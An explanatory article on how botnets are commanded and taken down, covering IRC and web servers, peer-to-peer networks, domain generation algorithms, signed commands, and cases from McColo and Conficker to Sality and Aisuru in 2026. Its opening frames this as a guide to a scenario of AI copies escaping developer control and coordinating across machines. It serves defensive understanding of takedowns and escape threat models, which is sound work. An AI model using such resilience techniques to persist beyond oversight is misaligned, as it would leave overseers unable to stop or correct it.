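# Central-server and peer-to-peer botnets: how they were commanded, how they were taken down, and what they suggest about rogue AI copies

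## Botnets, command channels and takedowns

A botnet is a set of infected machines, called bots, that carry out the commands of one operator. Botnets often contain many thousands of machines. The operator (older papers say "botmaster") installs malicious software through unpatched flaws, weak passwords or infected downloads, and can then control the machines from anywhere, usually without their owners noticing. Office computers, phones and household gadgets can all become bots. In March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany dismantled four botnets that together contained more than 3 million internet-connected devices, according to TechCentral.ie's *International effort shuts down long-running Sality botnet*.

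Botnet operators want other people's machines for their bandwidth, their innocent-looking IP addresses and whatever their owners type into them. *Recommendations for the Remediation of Bots in ISP Networks* (Livingood, Mody and O'Reirdan, 2012) lists spam, identity theft, fake clicks on advertisements, hosting illegal content, and distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which bots flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. One botnet can do several of these jobs in turn. Sality, which ran from 2003 until a takedown on 31 August 2026, could only fetch and install other malware, but its operator used it for many purposes. According to *Peer Pressure* (2026), the security company CrowdStrike's account of the takedown, Sality's main payload for the last eight years was a program that watched the clipboard for cryptocurrency addresses and replaced them with the operator's own. CrowdStrike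 estimates that it stole at least 12.1 million roubles, about $150,000. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the operator also used the bots to attack a forum where people were discussing the offensive against Kharkiv.

Writers on AI risk look at botnets to think about a scenario in which many copies of an AI model run on many machines outside its developer's control. Like the machines in a botnet, those copies would have to find one another, agree on what to do and recognise false messages. Botnet operators have tried to solve these problems for two decades while defenders worked against them.

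### What the command channel has to do

The command channel, or C2 (for "command and control"), carries orders to the bots and brings back data such as stolen passwords. *How to Steal a Botnet and What Can Happen When You Do* (Kemmerer, 2013), a set of lecture slides, lists its tasks as sending commands and returning results and status messages. In practice, bots and their operators need more than this. A new bot has only what its author built into it, so it needs a way to find the operator or other bots. It also needs a way to tell the operator's orders from those of a rival gang or the police. The operator will eventually want to replace the bot software, to fix a flaw or get past an antivirus product.

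A botnet may use more than one route for this traffic, and may lack some of these functions. In *SoK*, Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues compared eight families of peer-to-peer botnets and found that only three used no central servers. The other five kept some, for instance to collect stolen data. Sality could not update itself. It spread by attaching itself to program files, so a new version would have competed with the old one for the same files and split the botnet. CrowdStrike concludes that any weakness in how Sality's bots communicated was therefore permanent.

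### Names, addresses and home routers

Machines on the internet find each other by numeric IP addresses, but people and programs mostly use domain names. A program looks up a name in the Domain Name System (DNS) and gets back the address currently listed for it. Whoever controls the name can change that address at any time.

That is convenient for an operator. If the bots carry a name and a hosting company shuts down the server, the operator rents another and points the name at it. The weakness is that names come from registration companies, which courts can order to hand them over. (Some operators have their bots compute new names from the date, a method known as a domain generation algorithm.)

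Home routers matter just as much, though they get less attention. In a typical household, several devices share one public address. When a laptop contacts a website, the router records the outgoing connection, gives it a public port number, and uses that record to pass the reply back to the laptop. It discards unsolicited messages from outside because they match no record. This technique is called network address translation, or NAT, and firewalls filter in much the same way without the translation. *State of Peer-to-Peer (P2P) Communication across Network Address Translators (NATs)* (Srisuresh, Ford and Kegel, 2008) explains that this doesn't harm web browsers, which only make outgoing connections, but causes considerable trouble for programs that need to connect directly to each other. If both machines are behind routers, neither can simply open a connection to the other. The most reliable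 but least efficient remedy is to relay messages through a third machine with a public address, to which both have already connected.

A peer-to-peer botnet depends on a minority of its bots, called reachable peers, which other bots can contact from outside. When Rossow and colleagues crawled such botnets in November 2012, typically 60 to 87 per cent of the machines they found were behind routers, proxies or firewalls. The true share was probably higher, because a crawler finds only machines that other bots list, and most botnets list only reachable ones.

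IP addresses are also an unreliable way to count infected machines, because several machines can share one address behind a router, and one machine can go through many addresses as its internet provider reassigns them. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) reports Europol figures of more than 11 million addresses linked to Sality and up to one million infected machines at its peak. CrowdStrike counts over 15,000 infected machines at the time of the takedown. These numbers are consistent because they measure different things, but a headline that gives only one of them can mislead by a factor of hundreds.

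### How a bot recognises a genuine order

A digital signature uses two linked numbers, a secret key and a public key. The sender computes a third number, the signature, from the secret key and the exact text of a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches that text and that key. If even one character of the message changes, the check fails. No computer now in use can work out the secret key from the public key if the keys are long enough.

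An operator who uses signatures puts the public key in every bot and keeps the secret key, here called the signing key. Nugache, a botnet that appeared in 2006, already signed its commands this way. Sality bots carried public keys for checking the programs they received. CrowdStrike has published those keys in full so that companies can search their machines for them, without giving anyone the power to command the bots.

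A signature proves who wrote an order but nothing about the machine that delivered it. Rossow and colleagues treat this as a basic weakness of every botnet without a centre, because vouching for each member would require a trusted authority, which a self-organising network lacks. Sality's bots accepted as a peer any publicly reachable machine that answered correctly in their protocol, so defenders could get their own machines accepted too.

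### One order, 1,000 bots

Suppose an operator has 1,000 bots, all switched on, and wants them to install a new program. He signs the order. Every bot checks for new orders every 30 minutes, which is the interval Rossow and colleagues recorded for the peer-to-peer version of Zeus, a family of malware that steals banking passwords. (Real intervals ran from 30 seconds to Sality's 40 minutes.)

With a central server, the operator puts the order on the server. Each bot looks up the domain name, connects to the address it gets, downloads the order, checks the signature, installs the program and reports back. Routers don't block these connections, because the bots start them. Within half an hour all 1,000 bots have the order, and the operator has a complete list of them.

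To stop a central-server botnet, defenders only have to cut the bots off from one server. Seizing the server may interrupt it for only a few hours, since the operator can point the domain name at a new one, so it is better to take over the name. With a court order or the registration company's help, defenders can point the name at a sinkhole, a machine they run themselves. The bots keep calling every 30 minutes but get no orders. Shadowserver's *Sinkhole Events & Sinkhole HTTP Reports* (2022), a set of training slides from a non-profit foundation that passes infection data to network owners, lists what a sinkhole records about each call: the time, the address and port it came from, the network and city, and the name of the infection. One sample entry is for a device in Blantyre, Malawi, with an Android infection called Hummer.

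In a peer-to-peer (P2P) botnet, the bots pass messages among themselves instead of through a central server. Suppose the same 1,000 bots work this way, with 200 reachable peers and 800 bots behind routers. Each bot stores a peer list, which in this example holds the addresses of ten reachable peers picked at random. Every 30 minutes it contacts all ten and downloads any order it does not yet have. The operator sends the signed order to one reachable peer and disconnects.

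That peer appears on about 50 lists (1,000 bots with ten entries each, shared among 200 peers), so after the first round about 50 more bots have the order. About ten of those are reachable and can pass it on. After the second round about 440 bots have it, including 88 of the 200 reachable peers. A bot now misses the order only if all ten of its contacts are among the 112 reachable peers without it, a chance of about 0.56 to the tenth power, or 0.3 per cent. After the third round, an hour and a half from the start, all but two or three bots have the order. The 800 bots behind routers received it by requesting it from their peers, and they never passed it on.

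In this peer-to-peer botnet, removing the peer that first held the order achieves nothing once a round has passed, and the operator can use another peer next time. If the defender takes 100 of the 200 reachable peers offline at once, a bot loses touch only if all ten of its contacts were among them. The probability of that is one half to the tenth power, so about one bot in a thousand drops out. The botnet is held together by its 10,000 peer-list entries, so the defender has to remove them or replace them with the addresses of sinkholes. He can contact only the 200 reachable peers himself, and must wait for the other bots to call one of his machines.

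CrowdStrike and its partners did this to Sality by invalidating the real entries in the bots' lists, inserting sinkholes, and emptying the lists held by bots behind routers as those bots called in. The toy version leaves out defenses that made real attacks harder. Rossow and colleagues found that Sality bots kept a reputation score for each peer, that Zeus bots blocked machines that contacted them too aggressively, and that several botnets could recover through a backup command channel after a successful attack on their peer lists.

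In both versions of the toy example, the defender ends up with 1,000 machines contacting his sinkhole, but he cannot order them to remove the malware because he does not have the signing key.

### Cut off, cleaned, arrested

A takedown is an attempt to cut the operator off from the bots. Press reports of botnets "dismantled" or "shut down" tend not to distinguish this from cleaning the infected machines or arresting the operator, though each can happen without the others.

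Sality's bots can no longer receive new programs, but CrowdStrike warns that malware already installed on them remains active, so a clipboard program that was swapping payment addresses in August is presumably still doing so. Machines can stay infected for years after losing contact with their operators. An international operation disrupted Avalanche, a platform that ran command channels for 20 strains of malware, in 2016, and Shadowserver was still recording calls from Avalanche-linked infections in 2022.

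Cleaning is slow because it happens one machine at a time. The sinkhole's operator knows an infected machine's address, the internet provider knows which customer had it, and somebody has to persuade that customer to act. The SANS Internet Storm Center notes that success depends largely on cooperation between the sinkhole's operator and the provider. Livingood and colleagues warn that owners' attempts to remove malware are frequently unsuccessful, that wiping the disk and reinstalling everything is generally the only way to be sure, and that most people will need the manufacturer's help with a games console or smart appliance. Governments have occasionally done the work themselves. Shadowserver's *News & Insights* describes how the FBI, under a US court order, deleted the Qakbot malware from victims' computers in August 2023. The figure usually given for that operation, more than 700,000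 infected computers, comes from the Qakbot operator's database, which the FBI copied. It counts infections over the four years from July 2019, so it includes machines that may no longer have been in use by 2023. Deleting Qakbot also didn't remove other malware that had come in through it, so Shadowserver sent the old records to network owners.

Arrests are the hardest to get, and Kelihos, a P2P botnet used mainly for spam, shows why they matter. Researchers sinkholed one version in September 2011 and the next in March 2012, but the operator rebuilt each time, and a third version was running by the end of 2012. In 2017 police arrested Pyotr Levashov while defenders sinkholed the botnet again. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* identifies him as the main figure behind Kelihos and two earlier botnets, Storm and Waledac. An arrest alone would have left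 the bots infected and open to control by anyone else who held the signing key.

The U.S. Department of Justice published *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* on 1 September 2026, the day after the operation. By then, investigators had seized domains in the United States, their partners had acted against other domains in Europe, and victim notification had begun. The department announced no arrests.

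## Botnets commanded from a central server

Operators commanded the early large botnets through chat rooms. Internet Relay Chat (IRC) is a group chat system from 1988 in which people connect to a server, join a named channel and see every line that others type there. An IRC bot's code contains the name of a server and a channel, and often a password. The bot connects, joins the channel under an invented nickname and waits. The operator joins the same channel and types an order, such as an instruction to flood a certain website for ten minutes. The server sends that line to everyone in the channel, so all the bots receive it within a second or two. They carry out the order and may send back a result.

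IRC suited operators because the server software already existed, but few people need IRC on office computers, so the traffic stands out and a firewall can block it. A researcher who extracts the server's name and password from a captured bot can also join the channel and watch.

Many operators therefore moved to web servers. A web bot sends what looks like an ordinary page request every few minutes, with an identification number and some details of the machine. If an order is waiting, the server includes it in the reply. This traffic is much harder to tell apart from browsing, but a bot doesn't receive an order until its next request.

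Aisuru, a botnet of home routers, cameras and similar devices that appeared in 2024, combines the two. The security company Bitsight recorded its orders from February to June 2026 and describes how bots receive them in *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* The operators keep the encoded addresses of their current servers in a short text record attached to a domain name. A bot reads the record, connects to a server, agrees on an encryption key with it and sends a login message describing the device. The connection then stays open, as in IRC. The bot and server exchange small messages to check that it still works, until an attack order arrives with the method, duration and targets.

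The open line matters because Aisuru's operators sell short attacks, which are useful only if the bots start together. Bitsight logged 66,596 attack orders against 10,234 addresses, and 98 per cent of the attacks lasted 60 seconds, a common length when operators rent out a botnet. The logins also give the operators an up-to-date list of their bots, so they know how much attack capacity they have to sell. They can update the bot software by putting one new file on one server.

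### Where defenders can cut

A central server depends on the machine it runs on, the company that connects that machine to the internet, and usually a domain name. Defenders can target any of these.

To seize a command server, police need a warrant or the hosting company's consent in the country where the server is located. The seizure may interrupt the botnet for only a few hours, but it also gives police evidence, sometimes including the operator's inventory, which the FBI obtained in the Qakbot case.

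A hosting company buys its connection from larger networks, known as upstream providers, which can cut it off without going to court. This disconnects every server at the host, including those of innocent customers. A large carrier can also discard all traffic to a single address (null-routing). The American carrier Lumen has done this on a large scale to the Aisuru botnet and its offshoot Kimwolf. Security Affairs reported that Lumen had blocked over 550 command servers (*Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers*), and by March 2026 The Hacker News was reporting nearly 1,000. The increase reflects how fast the operators replaced servers as much as it reflects Lumen's diligence, and Lumen can discard only the traffic that crosses its own network.

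How hard it is to take a domain name depends on where it is registered. American courts can readily act against names registered in the United States. Aisuru's main name in early 2026 ended in .su, the old Soviet suffix, and was registered through a Russian company, R01. But it still stopped working around 27 March, eight days after an international operation against the botnet. Bitsight concludes from the registration records that R01 and the .su registry suspended the name, since its registration had been paid through June. R01 belongs to the same corporate group as REG.RU, and Bitsight later logged 215 orders to attack REG.RU's addresses. The attacks may have been revenge, or a customer may have paid for them.

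### McColo, November 2008

In 2008 several of the largest spam botnets kept their command servers at one hosting company, McColo of San Jose, California. Researchers believed that the bots commanded from there sent more than 75 per cent of the world's spam, according to Virus Bulletin's *Disconnection of dubious provider sees spam levels plummet* (2008). Brian Krebs, then a security writer at the Washington Post, spent several months collecting evidence and took it to McColo's two main upstream providers, which disconnected the company on 11 November.

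Spam fell almost at once, but estimates of the drop varied. Spamhaus, which publishes lists of addresses known to send spam, saw about 60 per cent fewer delivery attempts, while other reports ranged from 5 to 90 per cent. Spamhaus suspects that the low figures came from companies that counted only the mail left after a blocklist had refused known bots. Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge found something similar in the mail of a medium-sized internet provider. Virus Bulletin's *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (2009) reports that total spam dropped significantly, but that not every recipient noticed and some anti-spam methods became less effective, because the shutdown had mostly removed the spam that was easiest to block.

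The shutdown left the bots themselves untouched. When McColo got back online through another carrier, Telia, its bots began sending spam again during the few hours before Telia cancelled the connection. *Mega-D Botnet on the Comeback* (Hines, 2008) reports that in the days after the shutdown some experts counted hundreds of thousands of stranded PCs still trying to reach their servers.

Spam volumes began to climb after two weeks. Google figures cited in Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) show a full recovery in the second half of March, four months after the shutdown. Dark Reading's *Eleven* (2009) reports a claim by the German email-security firm eleven that average volumes were back to their old level in the first week of February. Each company measured its own customers' mail, so the two dates need not conflict.

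eWeek's *Botnets Still Fighting McColo Hangover* gives figures from the security company Marshal8e6 that explain why one disconnection did so much. Just before it, three botnets, Srizbi, Mega-D and Rustock, sent nearly 70 per cent of all spam between them. None of the three died with McColo. Srizbi's operator won bots back through domain names that the bots computed for themselves, and Mega-D was recovering by December.

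### Mega-D, Bredolab and Rustock

The next attempts targeted one botnet at a time and tried to block more of its communication routes at once. In early November 2009 the security company FireEye persuaded hosting companies to drop Mega-D's servers and registrars to drop its domain names, and it registered spare names that the bots would try next. MessageLabs, an email-filtering company, estimated that Mega-D sent 11.8 per cent of all spam on 1 November and less than 0.1 per cent three days later. Roughly 250,000 machines contacted FireEye's sinkhole. But the operators still had their malware and customers, and by early 2010 Mega-D was again one of the larger sources of spam.

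Dutch police had an easier target in October 2010, because Bredolab's operator rented his servers from a single Dutch hosting company. They seized control of 143 servers. Bredolab installed other criminals' malware for a fee, and prosecutors said it had infected at least 30 million computers since July 2009, a cumulative figure that must include many machines cleaned long before the raid. The police then used the botnet to send its victims a program that opened a warning page. This worked only because the bots installed what the servers sent them, and bots that checked signatures would have ignored the program. Before Armenian police arrested the operator at Yerevan airport, he used some 220,000 machines he still controlled to attack the hosting company.

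Rustock's software contained the IP addresses of its servers, so taking its domain names would have left most of the command channel working. Microsoft sued the unknown operators in a federal court in Seattle and obtained an order allowing it to seize the servers. On 16 March 2011, its staff and US marshals removed equipment from five hosting companies in seven American cities. Microsoft also worked with authorities abroad to stop the operators from registering backup domain names. Microsoft estimated that Rustock had about one million infected computers and could send 30 billion spam messages a day. MessageLabs saw global spam fall by about a third within days, and Rustock did not come back.

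The same botnet had survived the loss of McColo in 2008. The 2011 takedown differed in that Microsoft found all the servers first, seized them on one day and blocked the backup domain names. Such an operation takes months of preparation, and every server has to be somewhere a court order or a cooperative authority can reach.

### Four botnets in March 2026

Central-server botnets are still common. Emotet, Trickbot and Qakbot all took orders from servers their operators ran, and so did the botnets behind the largest denial-of-service attacks on record. On 19 March 2026 the United States acted against four of these, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, while Canadian and German police moved against their suspected operators. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), the botnets had hijacked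 more than three million devices, mostly things like digital video recorders, web cameras and WiFi routers. Some of the attacks measured about 30 terabits per second. According to court documents, Aisuru issued more than 200,000 attack orders, JackSkid 90,000, Kimwolf 25,000 and Mossad 1,000.

Part of this growth came from a new way to reach devices behind home routers. Kimwolf, which its operators seeded from Aisuru in October 2025, spread through residential proxy networks, services that rent out the internet connections of ordinary households. These gave it access to badly secured devices, mostly cheap Android TV boxes, whose routers would have blocked direct connections from outside. The security firm Synthient disclosed the weakness on 2 January 2026, and KrebsOnSecurity's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026) says this slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but rival botnets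 copied the method. JackSkid averaged over 150,000 victims a day in the first two weeks of March, by Lumen's count.

Investigators from the US Defense Department's inspector general seized American-registered domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure. According to Pulsedive's *The Operations of the Swarm*, the affidavit identifies Kimwolf's command servers as virtual machines rented from DigitalOcean, a mainstream cloud company. Nothing in the Justice Department's announcement suggests that anyone cleaned the infected devices. The stated aim was to disrupt the botnets' communications to limit new infections and attacks.

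Bitsight logged around 1,559 attack orders a day from Aisuru in the three weeks before the operation. Orders then fell from 686 to zero overnight. As the operators tried to recover, Bitsight counted 123 server addresses in the week of 24 March that it had never seen before. It recorded no orders until 15 April, when it found a new version of the bot that used a new domain name. From then on Aisuru averaged 521 orders a day, with outages lasting several days, and usually ran on a single server. Part of the gap in orders may be a gap in the data, because Bitsight's monitoring stopped working when the old domain went down, and the operators could have been commanding newer bots before Bitsight found one. The lower rate after that gap is firmer evidence that the operation weakened Aisuru, since it lasted for months.

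Aisuru had come back before. In APNIC's *Botnets never die* (2025), the Chinese security group XLab reports that it went quiet after being exposed in September 2024 and returned within weeks under new names. This time it came back smaller, and at the end of June its operators switched to using their bots to find other poorly secured devices on the same home networks and install software that turns them into proxies for rent.

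Kimwolf outlasted the seizures and an arrest. Canadian police detained a 23-year-old Ottawa man on 20 May, and KrebsOnSecurity's *Alleged Kimwolf Botmaster 'Dort' Arrested, Charged in U.S. and Canada* (2026) reports that investigators traced him through IP addresses, account details, transaction records and messages. He had earlier told Krebs that someone was impersonating him. On 7 July Bitsight observed Kimwolf installing the same proxy software as Aisuru, through the same relay server. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* describes a newer version that had been active since February, a month before the seizures, and says it is unclear whether the original operators made it. Bitsight did not track JackSkid or Mossad, so its figures don't show whether those botnets recovered.

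Large attacks in general did not decline that spring. IT Masters Mag's *Ataques DDoS de +1 Tbps se multiplicaron por seis* reports that Cloudflare, which shields websites from such floods, stopped 130 attacks above one terabit per second in the first quarter of 2026 and 805 in the second. Cloudflare counted 251 in the third quarter. These totals cover every attacker, so they don't show that the seizures failed, but removing the command servers of four leading botnets was not enough to hold down the number of very large attacks for even one quarter.

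### Why operators still use one server

Operators know about the single point of failure. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that in January 2026 people around Kimwolf were complaining in a Telegram group that they couldn't find reliable "bulletproof" hosting, from companies that ignore abuse complaints. They kept the central design anyway, and it is hard to see what other design would suit a business that rents out one-minute attacks. In the earlier example of 1,000 bots, an order took an hour and a half to pass from peer to peer. A peer-to-peer botnet that checked for orders more often would be faster, but its operator still wouldn't know how many bots had received the order or when they would start.

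Peer-to-peer bots also have to accept messages from unknown machines, which is how defenders got their own machines into the Sality botnet. Defenders can't get in this way when bots talk only to their operator's server, but they can still run a captured bot and record its orders, as Bitsight did.

The damage from losing a server also tends to be temporary, because an operator who can't recover his old bots can infect new ones. Ryan English of Lumen's research team told The Hacker News that "there are just so many devices out there that are vulnerable". Aisuru's operators lost at most four weeks of business, and about two-thirds of their volume afterwards. Those losses were serious, but rebuilding around peer lists would have meant giving up the speed their customers paid for.

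The newest Kimwolf version changes only the weakest part of the old design, which was how bots found the server. They now look up its address on a blockchain, which has no registrar to receive a court order, but they still get their commands from a server.

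## Generated domain names and the Conficker worm

Losing a server harms an operator much less if his bots can find the next one. One early way to arrange this was fast flux. The operator lists the addresses of a few infected machines under his domain name and replaces them with others every few minutes. Those machines relay traffic to the real server, whose address never appears in the listing. A defender who blocks the listed addresses stops only a handful of home computers that were about to be replaced anyway. But the bots still depend on the domain name, and Symantec, the antivirus company, points out that fast flux gives no protection once defenders block the name.

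Domain generation algorithms remove a botnet's dependence on any single domain name. Each bot carries code that turns a seed, usually the date, into a list of random-looking names with endings such as .com or .info. Every bot that has the right date computes the same list, and so does the operator, who registers one of the names and points it at his server. The bots try the names in turn. Most lookups fail because nobody has registered those names, but one leads to the server. The list changes the next day, so seizing today's name disrupts the operator's control for only a few hours.

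Each day the operator needs only one of the generated names, while the defenders need all of them. But the names are computed from the date, which the defenders also know. Once researchers have extracted the algorithm from a captured bot, they can compute the names the bots will try months from now, register some of them and count the machines that connect. If the bots obey whichever server answers, the researchers could also command them, and so could a rival criminal. Symantec describes this as the downside of having so many meeting places.

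### Srizbi and Torpig

After the McColo shutdown, Srizbi's bots fell back on domain names that they computed. FireEye, working with Microsoft, the registry company Verisign and others, registered those names before the operators could. This kept the operators out for about two weeks, until the money for registering names ran out and they got their bots back. FireEye also gave internet providers details of affected customers, hoping to clean some of the 100,000 infected machines. *Conficker Working Group* (2011), the Rendon Group's study for the US Department of Homeland Security, concludes that the attempt on Srizbi failed but showed that the method could work. The study is based on interviews with 15 participants in the later and much larger effort against Conficker.

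Early in 2009 Brett Stone-Gross and other university researchers used the same weakness to take over the botnet of Torpig, a program that steals banking passwords. They worked out which domain names the bots would try next and registered some before the operators did, and for ten days the bots reported to them. Because each bot identified itself, the researchers could count machines as well as IP addresses, and they found far more addresses than machines.

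### Conficker's first versions

Conficker's operators had already guarded against such a takeover when they released their worm, a program that spreads between computers by itself. On 23 October 2008 Microsoft issued an emergency patch for a flaw that let attackers run code on a Windows computer over the network, without its user doing anything. Conficker started using the flaw four weeks later. SRI International, a non-profit research institute, monitors a range of internet addresses to detect outbreaks. For most of 20 November about 3,000 infected computers an hour probed those addresses, and by nine the next morning the figure was 115,000.

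In *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009) reverse-engineered the first versions at SRI. A bot running version A took the date from a popular website's reply, such as Google's or Baidu's, and computed 250 domain names under five endings: .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz. It went through the whole list every three hours. If one of the names led to a server that offered a program, the bot checked the program before running it.

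Conficker's bots checked each program for the operators' signature, as Sality's bots did. The operators computed a hash of the program, a short fingerprint of the file, then signed the hash and also used it as the password to encrypt the program. A bot recovered the hash from the signature, decrypted the program with it, and ran the program only if it matched the hash. Several researchers easily worked out the algorithm that generated Conficker's domain names, so they could register the names and watch the bots connect, but they could not give the bots orders.

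Version B, released on 29 December, used a different seed, so its 250 names never matched version A's. It added the endings .ws, .cn and .cc. It copied itself onto USB sticks and tried more than 240 common passwords on other computers in the same network. The operators lengthened their key from 1,024 bits to about 4,096 and adopted MD6, a hash function that the cryptographer Ronald Rivest had published only that October.

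Rivest's group then found a programming error in its own MD6 code and quietly released a correction in January. *Conficker C Analysis* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) confirmed that version B contained the error and that nobody could use it to take control of the bots. The next major version contained Rivest's correction, so whoever ran Conficker was following cryptography news and had the skill to act on it.

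Estimates of Conficker's size varied as widely as those for Sality. Porras and colleagues registered some of the generated names and counted the IP addresses that contacted them. They saw about 500,000 addresses with version A on a typical day, but the running total passed four million and kept growing by about 100,000 a day, probably in large part because addresses were reassigned. In all, they saw 4.7 million addresses with version A and 6.7 million with version B. They estimated that fewer than one million machines with version A and fewer than three million with version B were active.

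Each bot also reported to the server how many machines it had infected, and the security company F-Secure had used these reports to estimate the size of the botnet. When Porras and colleagues added them up, the top seven countries alone came to over 27 million infections. They suspected that bots were re-infecting one another and counting each re-infection. F-Secure's Tom Gaffney put the peak at 15 million machines, which other researchers thought was too high.

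### The Conficker Working Group

In January 2009, Support Intelligence was paying to register 500 Conficker names a day, the combined total of the daily lists for versions A and B. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) gives an account from inside ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system. Other security companies had begun to contribute, but Neustar, which ran the .biz ending, concluded that the arrangement couldn't last and contacted ICANN's security advisers. Support Intelligence had already asked ICANN for financial relief on 28 January.

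A better route was to go through the registries. A registry keeps the master list of names under one ending, and it can block a name so that nobody can buy it. Three companies, Verisign, Neustar and Afilias, managed all five of version A's endings. In early February, their staff met people from Microsoft, the FBI, ICANN and several research groups at a conference in Atlanta on threats to the domain name system, and they agreed to block the names together. ICANN waived its fees for Conficker names, something no registry had asked it to do before.

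Version B also used .cn, so the group needed help from China's registry, which has close ties to the government. Members had worried about this, but the registry agreed soon after a public holiday and blocked every name on the list. Some analysts told the Rendon Group that the registry also took over names that already had owners, without investigating them first. China ran its own sinkhole, and sharing the data with the Americans caused conflict.

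On 12 February Microsoft announced the partnership, soon known as the Conficker Working Group, and offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest and conviction of the worm's authors. By then the group had registered every domain name that Conficker would generate over the next ten days.

Four days later researchers received a new version, which SRI called B++. It used the same domain names as B, but Porras and colleagues found two additional ways to update it. Both let another computer contact the bot directly and tell it where to fetch a program. The bot still checked the signature, so the operators could open these routes without giving anyone else control of the botnet.

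### From 250 names to 50,000

A much bigger change came on the evening of 4 March, when the operators began upgrading machines to version C. (Microsoft calls this version D, and B++ version C. The labels here are SRI's.)

| Version | Appeared | Names per day | Top-level domains | How a bot could get an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | November 2008 | 250, with every bot trying all of them every 3 hours | 5 | Generated names |
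| B | December 2008 | 250, with every bot trying all of them every 2 hours | 8 | Generated names |
| B++ | February 2009 | As in B | 8 | Generated names, or direct contact from another computer |
| C | March 2009 | 50,000 from 1 April, with each bot trying 500 of them once | 110 | Generated names, or other bots |

Porras and colleagues reconstructed the new routine from the code. A bot computed the day's 50,000 names, picked 500 at random, and tried each once. If the operators registered a single name, a given bot had a 1 per cent chance of trying it. If they registered one name a day, it would take about 69 days for half the bots to make contact, because 0.99^69 is about one half.

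The operators could speed this up cheaply. Ten names a day would reach half the bots in a week, and 100 names would reach about 63 per cent of them on the first day. (All this assumes that the machines stay on long enough, since Porras and colleagues found that a bot could take more than four hours to work through its 500 names.)

The defenders had to block 50,000 names a day, or more than 18 million a year. If they had blocked 99.9 per cent of a day's list, the operators could still have reached about 39 per cent of the bots that day by registering the remaining 50 names.

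A missed name exposed fewer bots in version C than in the earlier versions. Every A or B bot tried every name on its list, so one missed name exposed all the bots of that version that were online that day. One missed C name exposed only 1 per cent. But once a version C bot had downloaded a program and verified its signature, it offered the program to other bots. If a million machines were running version C, one missed name would expose 10,000 of them, each able to supply others, so the operators did not have to wait 69 days.

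Conficker C's peer-to-peer channel also worked differently from Sality's. *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) describes how bots found one another by scanning, or trying internet addresses until another infected machine answered. Defenders therefore had no stored peer lists to fill with sinkholes, although Porras and colleagues did not rule out that the bots also carried a starting list. But they expected network administrators to recognise version C easily from the scanning traffic, and from the hundreds of failed lookups each bot would make every day once it started trying domain names.

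Some members of the Working Group suspected that the 50,000 names were a decoy, and that the operators had always planned to reach their bots through the peer-to-peer channel while the defenders exhausted themselves blocking names.

### Organising 110 registries

The group decided to block the names anyway. It had less than four weeks between the first upgrades and 1 April, when version C would start trying them. Most of the 110 top-level domains now belonged to individual countries, each with its own registry and laws. The names fell under 116 endings (some countries use more than one, such as .bo and .com.bo), so a typical ending received about 430 names a day.

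ICANN had never tried to reach all the national registries in an emergency, and Piscitello reports that some of its contact details were wrong or led to people without authority to act. The group prepared a briefing pack explaining the threat and what each registry had to do. Some registries wanted to check their national rules first, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. A few refused to block names without a court order, which was a serious obstacle because the list changed every day and even one day's delay could let a name through. Still, the great majority cooperated. It helped that the list depended only on the date, so the group could compute names far in advance, and ICANN later sent out the lists once a quarter.

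Many of the computed names were already registered. Some were only four letters long, and a list of 50,000 names a day was bound to include the names of real websites. Even the shorter list of the earlier versions included a name belonging to Southwest Airlines, which millions of infected machines would have contacted on 13 March. The traffic could have slowed the airline's website or taken it down, so the company redirected the traffic to one of the group's sinkholes.

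For each such collision, someone had to find out who owned the site. If the working group couldn't establish that a site was legitimate, the registry or the company that had sold the name took the site down. Quite often the site was spreading other malware. The Rendon Group reports that only a few legitimate owners complained of wrongful shutdowns and that they soon got their sites back. It concedes that some might question the working group's authority to take sites down without a regulator's oversight. Its evidence for the low error rate comes mostly from the people who decided which sites to take down.

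### What failed

The most damaging mistakes came in March, while the working group was still recruiting registries. On 10 and 17 March it failed to register names on the older, shorter lists, and the operators used those names to upgrade more machines to version C. The Rendon Group mainly blames human error, such as mistakes in generating the lists. Most of the working group's members were volunteers with other jobs, and nobody had time to check the lists twice.

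The Rendon Group's history puts the number of missed domain names at two in one place and three in another. The third may be the one that delivered the first upgrades on 4 March. Porras and colleagues believed that those upgrades had also come through generated names, which the Conficker Working Group had supposedly blocked. On 19 March one member of the working group wrote to the others, "We've lost the battle from a/b to c." Nearly a million machines eventually moved to version C, but several times as many stayed on the older versions.

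On 1 April, after weeks of alarming press coverage, nothing happened. The defenders had organised more than 100 registries to block version C's domain names, and according to the Rendon Group they blocked all of them. That is hard to reconcile with its own report that a few countries considered the blocking illegal, and the operators may simply have registered no names that day. They did not need the names, because they could also reach the C bots through the peer-to-peer channel. About a week later they used that channel to send version E, which installed a fake antivirus program and the spam software Waledac and was set to delete itself on 3 May.

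The Working Group's members nevertheless think it achieved its main goal. Nearly everyone interviewed thought it had prevented the operators from regaining control of the botnet. This looks right for the several million machines still running versions A and B, which could get instructions mainly through the generated domain names. The Rendon Group knows of no successful update after the March mistakes.

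It is less clear whether the blocking made the operators give up. They never used Conficker for anything worse than spam and fake antivirus software, and according to the study, they don't seem to have tried their hardest. The press attention may have frightened them, or they may have found a buyer for the botnet's services and been content with that. Nobody had publicly identified them by the time of the study, so researchers could not ask them why they stopped.

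Members judged the effort to clean infected machines much more harshly. Some called it an "absolute failure", and millions of computers stayed infected for years. Version C declined faster than the others, probably because, unlike A and B, it had no code for spreading to new machines, so the operators permanently lost every computer that somebody cleaned or threw away. Between April and December 2009, the number of addresses seen with version C fell from over a million to between 300,000 and 400,000.

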